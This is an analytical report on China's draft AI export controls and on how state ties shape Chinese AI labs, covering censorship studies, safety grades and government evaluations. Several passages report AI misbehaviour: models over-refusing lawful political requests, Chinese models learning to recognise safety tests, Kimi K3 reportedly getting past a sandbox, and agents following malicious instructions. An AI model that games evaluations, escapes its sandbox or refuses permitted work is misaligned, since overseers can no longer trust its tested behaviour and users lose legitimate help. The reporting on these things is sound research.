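The October draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26. Six of the bans and 17 of the restrictions concern AI, and the rest cover biomedicine and solar power. The law firm Akin summarises the AI entries in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

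| Field | Proposed ban | Proposed licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" and offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service; core technology of the largest or highest-ranked models |
| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Task planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set performance levels |
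| Cyberattacks | AI that writes and alters malicious code able to attack such systems | AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities |
| Chips and computing | None | Design of some AI and memory chips; technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Media and language | Some systems for verifying synthetic media | Accurate deepfake detectors, voiceprint recognition, translation of Chinese and minority languages |

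The controls do not cover products made with a listed technology. A company could therefore sell a finished chip abroad without a technology licence, but it would need one to sell the know-how for designing the chip.

### Which models would need a licence

Two separate entries bring a large model under the licence requirement, and a model that meets either one is covered.

The first entry concerns models trained on important data. It applies even if the data itself stays in China, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out. A company can escape the entry if the public could lawfully obtain the data. It can also escape by meeting several conditions, all of which must hold:

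- Important data made up no more than 0.1% of the data used.
- It did not substantially improve the ability to develop core technology in the field concerned.
- The company took the necessary security measures.
- The model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

The first condition is generous for a large general model. If a laboratory trains on 30 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), 0.1% of that is 30 billion tokens, roughly the text of several hundred thousand books. The other conditions depend more on officials' judgement.

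The second entry concerns the core technology of powerful models. It applies if the model passes any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

Some news coverage combined the two entries. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described controls on models trained on important data "and" containing at least 2 trillion parameters. Akin, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk all treat the parameter count as enough by itself to trigger controls. If Bloomberg's wording were right, a laboratory could avoid the parameter test by keeping important data out of its training set, which the law firms' reading would not allow.

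"Core technology" includes the finished weights, key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for making training and use more efficient. A company that shared only its training methods with a foreign partner might therefore need a licence.

No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, according to estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ limit. The Biden administration used the same threshold in its 2023 executive order on AI, and California uses it in its AI safety law, which fits the ministry's statement that it had followed international practice.

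The parameter test covers more Chinese models because many laboratories short of computing power use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, it would have needed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the limit on training operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need about 4.3 × 10²⁶, which is over the limit.

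Epoch AI counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai were below that size, but ChinaTalk expects their next models to exceed it. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A developer could design a model to stay just under 2 trillion.

The ranking test is the hardest to predict. The drafters refer to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, but name none. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, how often people use it worldwide, its safety or the efficiency of its training. Testers often disagree, so a small model might need a licence because it came tenth on one list, then no longer need one after the next round of releases.

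The commerce ministry says companies will still be able to export the great majority of AI technology freely, and that it will remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated. The controls could soon cover most of the leading laboratories' main models unless the ministry also raises the 2 trillion limit as models grow.

### Kimi K3 and four ways abroad

Kimi K3 meets the parameter test, so its core technology would need a licence regardless of the data Moonshot used. Moonshot's obligations then depend on how the technology leaves China.

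| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishing the weights for anyone to download | An export, with an automatic licence; weights already public are exempt |
| Letting foreigners use the model through an API, a connection to Moonshot's servers in China | Outside the controls |
| Running the model on a foreign cloud | An export; an automatic licence is possible on Moonshot's own cloud |
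| Selling Moonshot to a foreign buyer | Registration now; probably a licence once the rules are final |

The controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The exemption would cover any K3 weights that Moonshot had already published, but not the training code or checkpoints it kept to itself. A new release would count as an export, according to OhmyNews. The ministry promises automatic licences for such releases and says companies will essentially be able to export as soon as they file. It promises the same for joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards and sending chip designs to foreign factories.

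A foreign customer who sends K3 a question through its API receives an answer but not the weights, so the ministry does not regard this as a transfer of technology. The same applies to apps, online software and small versions that run on a phone or computer. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that the ministry has not defined a small version in detail, so a company cannot rely on the label alone. Data protection rules still apply to the questions and answers.

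If Moonshot copies unpublished weights to a data centre abroad, that counts as an export even if it keeps full control of the servers. The ministry considers a company's own foreign cloud relatively low-risk and would allow an automatic licence for it. A company that runs its model on a foreign company's cloud, as Z.ai does through Amazon Web Services, would probably need an ordinary licence if the model were covered and its weights were not public.

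Exporters must register when the owner or actual controller of Chinese technology changes to a foreign entity. ChinaTalk expects the final rules to require an export licence for such deals and says moving a headquarters abroad would not avoid this. Officials used an investment review to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus, so the new rules would give the commerce ministry a second way to stop a similar sale. The provision would apparently not apply to a foreign investor that bought a small stake without gaining control.

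Under the draft rules, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence, with officials reviewing the transaction, to license unpublished K3 weights to one foreign hospital. It would get an automatic licence to publish the same weights to the whole world, after which the hospital could download them and any foreign cloud company could host them. The draft is therefore, oddly, stricter with developers who want to sell their technology privately than with those who give it away.

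### Registration before the rules are final

The interim registration applies to the listed technologies from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions. A company must register through the commerce ministry's online system before it does any of the following:

1. transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
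2. authorises people abroad to use technology from China, for example by licensing model weights;
3. passes into foreign ownership or control;
4. exports in any other way that the ministry later specifies.

The duty also covers exports that a company had started but not finished by 16 October. A laboratory partway through a licensing contract must therefore check whether it still has weights or code to deliver.

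Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They report the exporter, recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The form also has a space for exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release and code shared within a corporate group.

The ministry described registration, which is not a licence, as a way to learn what companies export and to prevent risks, and did not mention a power to refuse. Officials will also learn from the registrations how many transactions a final rule would affect.

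The first registrations were reported on 22 October, when the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing for use abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This took the two companies at most six days. The announcement did not name the models or explain which company had done what. The account has an interest in showing that the system does not obstruct business, so its announcement is weak evidence of how officials would treat a harder case, such as a foreign takeover.

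The draft's bans and licence requirements have no force until the ministries publish a final catalogue, and the ministries did not set a date for that. Law firm commentary published in the week after 15 November still described the entries as proposals, but the lawyers wrote it before the consultation closed. Akin noted that the ministry had not yet released all the details of the automatic licences. The scope of registration was also unsettled.

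### Safety, bargaining power or a technological lead

The commerce ministry gave safety as its first reason for the AI entries. Its spokesperson warned that attackers could use AI that writes malicious code to target infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that such tools could threaten national security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. Global Times reported that the ministry aimed to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which Xi had demanded in July and September. The ministry also spoke of preventing technology from getting out of control and spreading improperly.

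The entries on cyberattacks support this explanation. The ministry put the most dangerous abilities they describe in the prohibited group, for which it offers no automatic licences. A developer could not use the quick procedure to publish a program that rewrites its own malicious code to avoid detection. The API exemption also fits a concern about misuse, because a company that runs its own model can watch for attacks and cut off the customers responsible.

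The rest of the draft fits the explanation less well. Size and rank are crude measures of danger, and under the ranking test a model could need a licence because it was unusually safe or cheap to train. Officials would also be most lenient where misuse is hardest to stop. The developer of a 2-trillion-parameter model would get an automatic licence to publish its weights, even though nobody can recall published weights or prevent users from removing the safeguards. An export licence also would not stop an AI from escaping its operators inside China.

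Some commentators see the list as a source of bargaining power over Washington. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN presented it as retaliation for American limits on AI chips. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 argued that the United States controls the hardware while China controls applications and advanced manufacturing, so each now has something to withhold. The Associated Press's *China Moves to Curb Tech Exports, Including AI, Citing National Security Risks* (2026) also linked the proposal to the two countries' technology race.

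The timing suggests that the draft may be linked to China's relations with the United States. The ministries published it about three weeks after Xi's visit to the White House, and the consultation closed four days before he met Trump in Shenzhen. In the same week as the draft, China announced export controls on drones, tunnel boring machines and dredgers. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that Beijing was signalling that steadier relations with the West "do not mean it will stand still". The ministry denied targeting any country, as it had in 2020 when the revision affected TikTok.

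The AI entries give Beijing less leverage than its controls on rare earths. Foreign users mostly want API access or downloadable weights, and the draft lets them keep both. American companies also have strong models of their own. Beijing's leverage would grow if officials later withdrew the automatic licences, which they could do without adding any technology to the list. The ministry can also use the rules to reward partners, and has already promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, the body that China promotes for global AI governance.

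The draft's most likely aim is to keep know-how and companies in China. It covers the parts of a model that laboratories usually keep private, along with chip design and the technology for running large clusters. A competitor would need these to build the next model, whereas published weights mainly show how the last one turned out. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* said the aim was to prevent core technologies from leaving the country. HK01 called the listed technologies the country's "family assets" (家底) and argued that China should sell its products everywhere but keep its most advanced technology at home.

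Officials also had a recent reason to worry about losing companies. The Global Times commentary *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complained that American limits on investment in Chinese AI had led some American funds to demand that the start-ups they backed leave China. It described an AI video company that had closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. Chinese media had treated the departure of at least two companies, this one and Manus, as a national loss. The draft's provision on foreign control directly addresses such cases.

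"Keeping a lead" is only partly accurate for AI, because the best American models were still ahead. It fits solar power better, since Chinese companies dominate that industry and the draft would ban exports of the technology for making the newest cells. In AI, the government is protecting companies that are catching up and that win users abroad by giving their models away. Controls would hurt those companies, which may explain why officials made open release so easy.

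The three motives overlap in Chinese policy. ChinaTalk divides the AI entries into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect the state, but notes that Xi told a study session in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security. By that reasoning, the same list can cover both a laboratory's unpublished training methods and a program for attacking power stations.

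## How state ties show in what the laboratories do

By late 2026 the Chinese government could delay a laboratory's chatbot, restrict its researchers' travel and make it register exports. This power shows most clearly in how Chinese models answer questions about Chinese politics. Competition, scarce chips and the American lead explain more than state power does about the laboratories' safety work, their publishing of model weights and what their leaders say in public.

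### Political answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them from China. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. Most of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects that Chinese censors suppress, and 30 were less sensitive.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

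Regulation seems to explain at least part of why Chinese models refuse more often than foreign ones. Another possible cause is that they learn partly from Chinese texts that censors have already cleaned, which should make them refuse more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between the languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. Weaker technology or different customers could also be responsible, but these should have raised refusal rates just as much on less sensitive topics, where the Chinese models were much closer to the foreign ones.

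ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one whose version predated the 2023 chatbot rules. One model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated models' political caution from their general caution. They asked ten models to help with lawful, non-violent political activities, such as organising a petition. They then repeated each request, changing only the city names and the word for the government.

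| Models | Refusals when set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Moonshot's Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. A model that was just generally cautious would refuse at similar rates everywhere.

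The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise other people, but only 33% of requests to express an opinion. They often refused organising requests even when the activity supported the government. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese censors, who often leave criticism online but remove posts that could bring people together. But the models were less selective than the censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Three of the four models could reliably tell criticism from organising when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests. The researchers suggest that a company may block too much because regulators punish it for letting something through, while it loses little by blocking harmless criticism.

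The American models showed weaker versions of both patterns, so neither is exclusively Chinese. Liu and colleagues also found no statistically reliable sign that Chinese models, as a group, were more cautious about politics than about other harmful subjects. That difference disappeared when they left out two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini. Their best evidence is therefore how each model's behavior changed when only the place names were different.

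Refusals have become a less reliable measure of state control. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, October 2026) reports tests of Chinese and foreign models for the evaluation company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in Chinese, where the models avoided the request without openly refusing in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English.

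In Ozerov's tests, Chinese models were more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. They were generally less favourable when he told them that a US company was using them, and also less favourable when they ran as coding agents. One of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, replied "Yes" when he asked whether China violates human rights, and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a test of three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics, found that questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same answers as those in Mandarin. The results may differ because a company's own chatbot can have extra filters that a downloaded model lacks.

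Other tests also found a slant, although their sponsors have interests of their own:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government testing body, found four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers from DeepSeek's models as from American ones on sensitive political questions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).
- The German company Aleph Alpha, a competitor, tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. Only 17% to 41% of their answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).
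- Alibaba's Qwen denied that there were forced labour camps for Uyghurs, and answered a factual question about Winnie the Pooh with a warning to use respectful language, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. Critics of Xi have compared him to the bear. Hirundo, the Israeli start-up behind the research, plans to publish a "Westernized" version of Qwen.

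Some of the slant comes from training data, which affects American models too. A study in *Nature* found Chinese state media in the data developers use to train models, but Fortune (2026) notes that the findings do not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. Research for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were less likely to criticise authoritarian governments than governments of freer countries. Nicolas Suzor, who led the work, told the Wall Street Journal that one cause was a safety feature meant to protect users in countries where criticising the leader can lead to prison, according to UDN.

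Regulation is still the best explanation for the much larger effect in Chinese models. The chatbot rules and pre-launch tests directly target political content. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Pan and Xu cite the CAC's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign in which companies such as 360 improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive material.

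The rival explanations account for much less here. A shortage of chips doesn't make a model refuse to discuss a petition in Shanghai but help with one in Atlanta. Competition for foreign customers should push companies to censor less, since developers abroad already adapt Qwen to reduce its bias. Researchers cannot yet tell how much of the effect comes from filters, how much from deliberate training and how much from censored source material.

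### Safety commitments and outside grades

Chinese companies have made safety promises, but outsiders have found few published results. China's AI industry alliance issued voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The most detailed Chinese work on extreme risks has come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, which wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI. The laboratory also tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. According to Import AI, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, the laboratory found that some models posed more than trivial risks of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that reasoning models were generally more capable but less safe.

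The companies that build China's leading models had published less. In July 2026 seven experts, including the Beijing ethics specialist Zeng Yi, graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI. The index's "existential safety" category covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity.

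| Company | Country | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- | F | F |
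| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

The panel did not grade Moonshot. None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, and the reviewers wrote that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. They called it "complete passivity" for a developer of highly advanced AI to leave existential safety entirely to government guidance. The government's influence may therefore make companies meet a minimum standard on present harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba scored better than Meta. It may also give them a reason to stop there, because Chinese law does not require a framework for extreme risks.

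Chinese regulation can't fully explain the low grades, since Mistral and xAI failed under very different governments. Missing information also lowered some companies' grades. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, but Z.ai did, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately. Those with public chatbots already file test results with the CAC, which may reduce their incentive to publish them. The count covers only Chinese companies, so it does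 not show how they compare with American ones.

Government testers have looked directly at the safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gave mixed results:

- GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop a working attack on software as an agent.
- It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.
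- None of the publicly available methods for hijacking agents worked on it. A year earlier, CAISI had found DeepSeek's most secure model 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions of this kind.

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and in one of ten runs it completed an attack on a small simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, so the British participation makes the result more credible.

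The laboratories have weaker safeguards partly because their models trail the frontier. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It also did not gain full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. A developer whose model can do less damage has less reason to spend money restraining it. That excuse is weakening, since Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 had a month earlier.

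Competition and scarce chips may also affect safety work. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in The Korea Times. Every safety test takes time and computing power that a laboratory could use for its next model. But Z.ai faced the same regulator and chip shortage as other Chinese companies, and its GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than their models did, so a company's own choices make a difference.

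The CAC could require tests for cyber and biological misuse before it registers a chatbot, as it already does for political content. Nothing in these evaluations suggests that it has used registration to strengthen safeguards against such misuse. Concordia AI's monitoring also provides no evidence that it has done so for loss of control, where safety stagnated while protection against misuse improved.

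Some worrying behaviour has little to do with either government. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never identifying safety tests as tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. During one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

### Why the laboratories publish their weights

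Most of China's leading laboratories let anyone download their models. ChinaTalk attributes this to their position as "fast followers". They gave up revenue by publishing weights and designs, but won trust, recognition and users around the world. A company that is behind has trouble charging top prices, but customers may switch to its model if it is free and nearly as good.

The strategy worked. Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of use on OpenRouter, a platform for software developers, in late 2024 to more than 45% in June 2026, according to CBS News. Qwen had been downloaded more than 3 billion times by August. Uber Eats built its search and delivery functions on Qwen, and Airbnb's chief executive said his company relied heavily on it for customer service.

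Scarce chips strengthen the commercial motive for letting customers run models on their own machines, because the laboratory then does not need to supply the computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a November Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. American officials had tightened the rules on renting computing capacity in Asian data centres.

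Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about level with an American model released six months earlier. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that the gap could widen to nine months as American companies made their models harder to distil. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind. As long as they remain behind, open release makes commercial sense even without encouragement from Beijing.

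The timing also suggests commercial motives. DeepSeek released R1 openly before Xi met its founder, and made V4 run on Huawei chips before the state AI fund bought a stake. The fund's votes therefore give the state another means of influence, but they have had no visible effect so far on what DeepSeek releases. The French company Mistral also publishes its models' weights, and it too competes with larger American companies.

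Chinese policy makes open release easier. Under the October draft on export controls, publishing weights would need only an automatic licence. For now, the government gains from wider use of Chinese technology, and from wider exposure to official views where downloaded models still reflect their political training.

If a Chinese laboratory took the lead and still gave away its best model, government policy would become a better explanation for the practice. If it instead began to keep its best models to itself, the commercial explanation would look stronger, unless officials had ordered the change.

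### What company leaders say

In November 2025 a DeepSeek representative told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that AI would eventually free people from work entirely, which "will actually shake society to its core". According to Stephen G., he said replacing most human jobs would be the mark of the AI revolution's success. He also asked AI companies to warn the public which jobs would be lost first.

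The representative's warning departed from the official line, which presented AI as a source of new work. But the representative was speaking at a state event, and the human resources ministry was reportedly warning employers in private about AI layoffs at around that time. Officials may have welcomed the warning or merely tolerated it. Either way, an executive could contradict the government's optimism in public.

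The Korea Times reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". The warning matches the government's concern about agents, but developers' practical motives are enough to explain it, since customers will not give an agent access to their files if they cannot rely on it.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, questioned whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks too, though he acknowledged a need for balance. His remark is consistent with Beijing's hostility to American calls for a slowdown, and with the interests of Huawei, which sells the chips that faster development would require.

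The simplest explanation for Xu's view is that Chinese laboratories are behind, and the British and American tests of Kimi K3 partly support him. But the same model had reportedly got past a sandbox, so Chinese developers had already encountered one of the risks he had in mind. His argument is also not very reassuring about safety, because a laboratory that waits until it feels a risk to prepare for it will prepare too late.

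Officials have ways to discourage executives from speaking, including travel approval and the prospect of trouble with regulators. These cases do not show whether such pressure changed what anyone said, and there is no record of remarks that executives decided not to make. Public statements are therefore a poor guide to what people at the laboratories believe in private. Technical work is also easy to misread. Qian has argued that many Westerners underestimate China's progress on AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms, according to The Korea Times.

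### American laboratories and their government

Some state ties that seem particular to China also exist in the United States. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The American government delayed these leading models on national security grounds, while China's published measures that year left open release largely untouched.

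Military work also takes place in both countries. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. American officials accuse Alibaba and Z.ai of ties to the Chinese military, which both companies deny.

The larger differences are in political content and in a company's freedom to refuse government requests. American law does not require a developer to pass a test of its chatbot's political answers before launch. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, and the press covered the dispute widely. A Chinese laboratory that turned down a similar request would have strong reasons to keep quiet, so outsiders can't tell how often this has happened.
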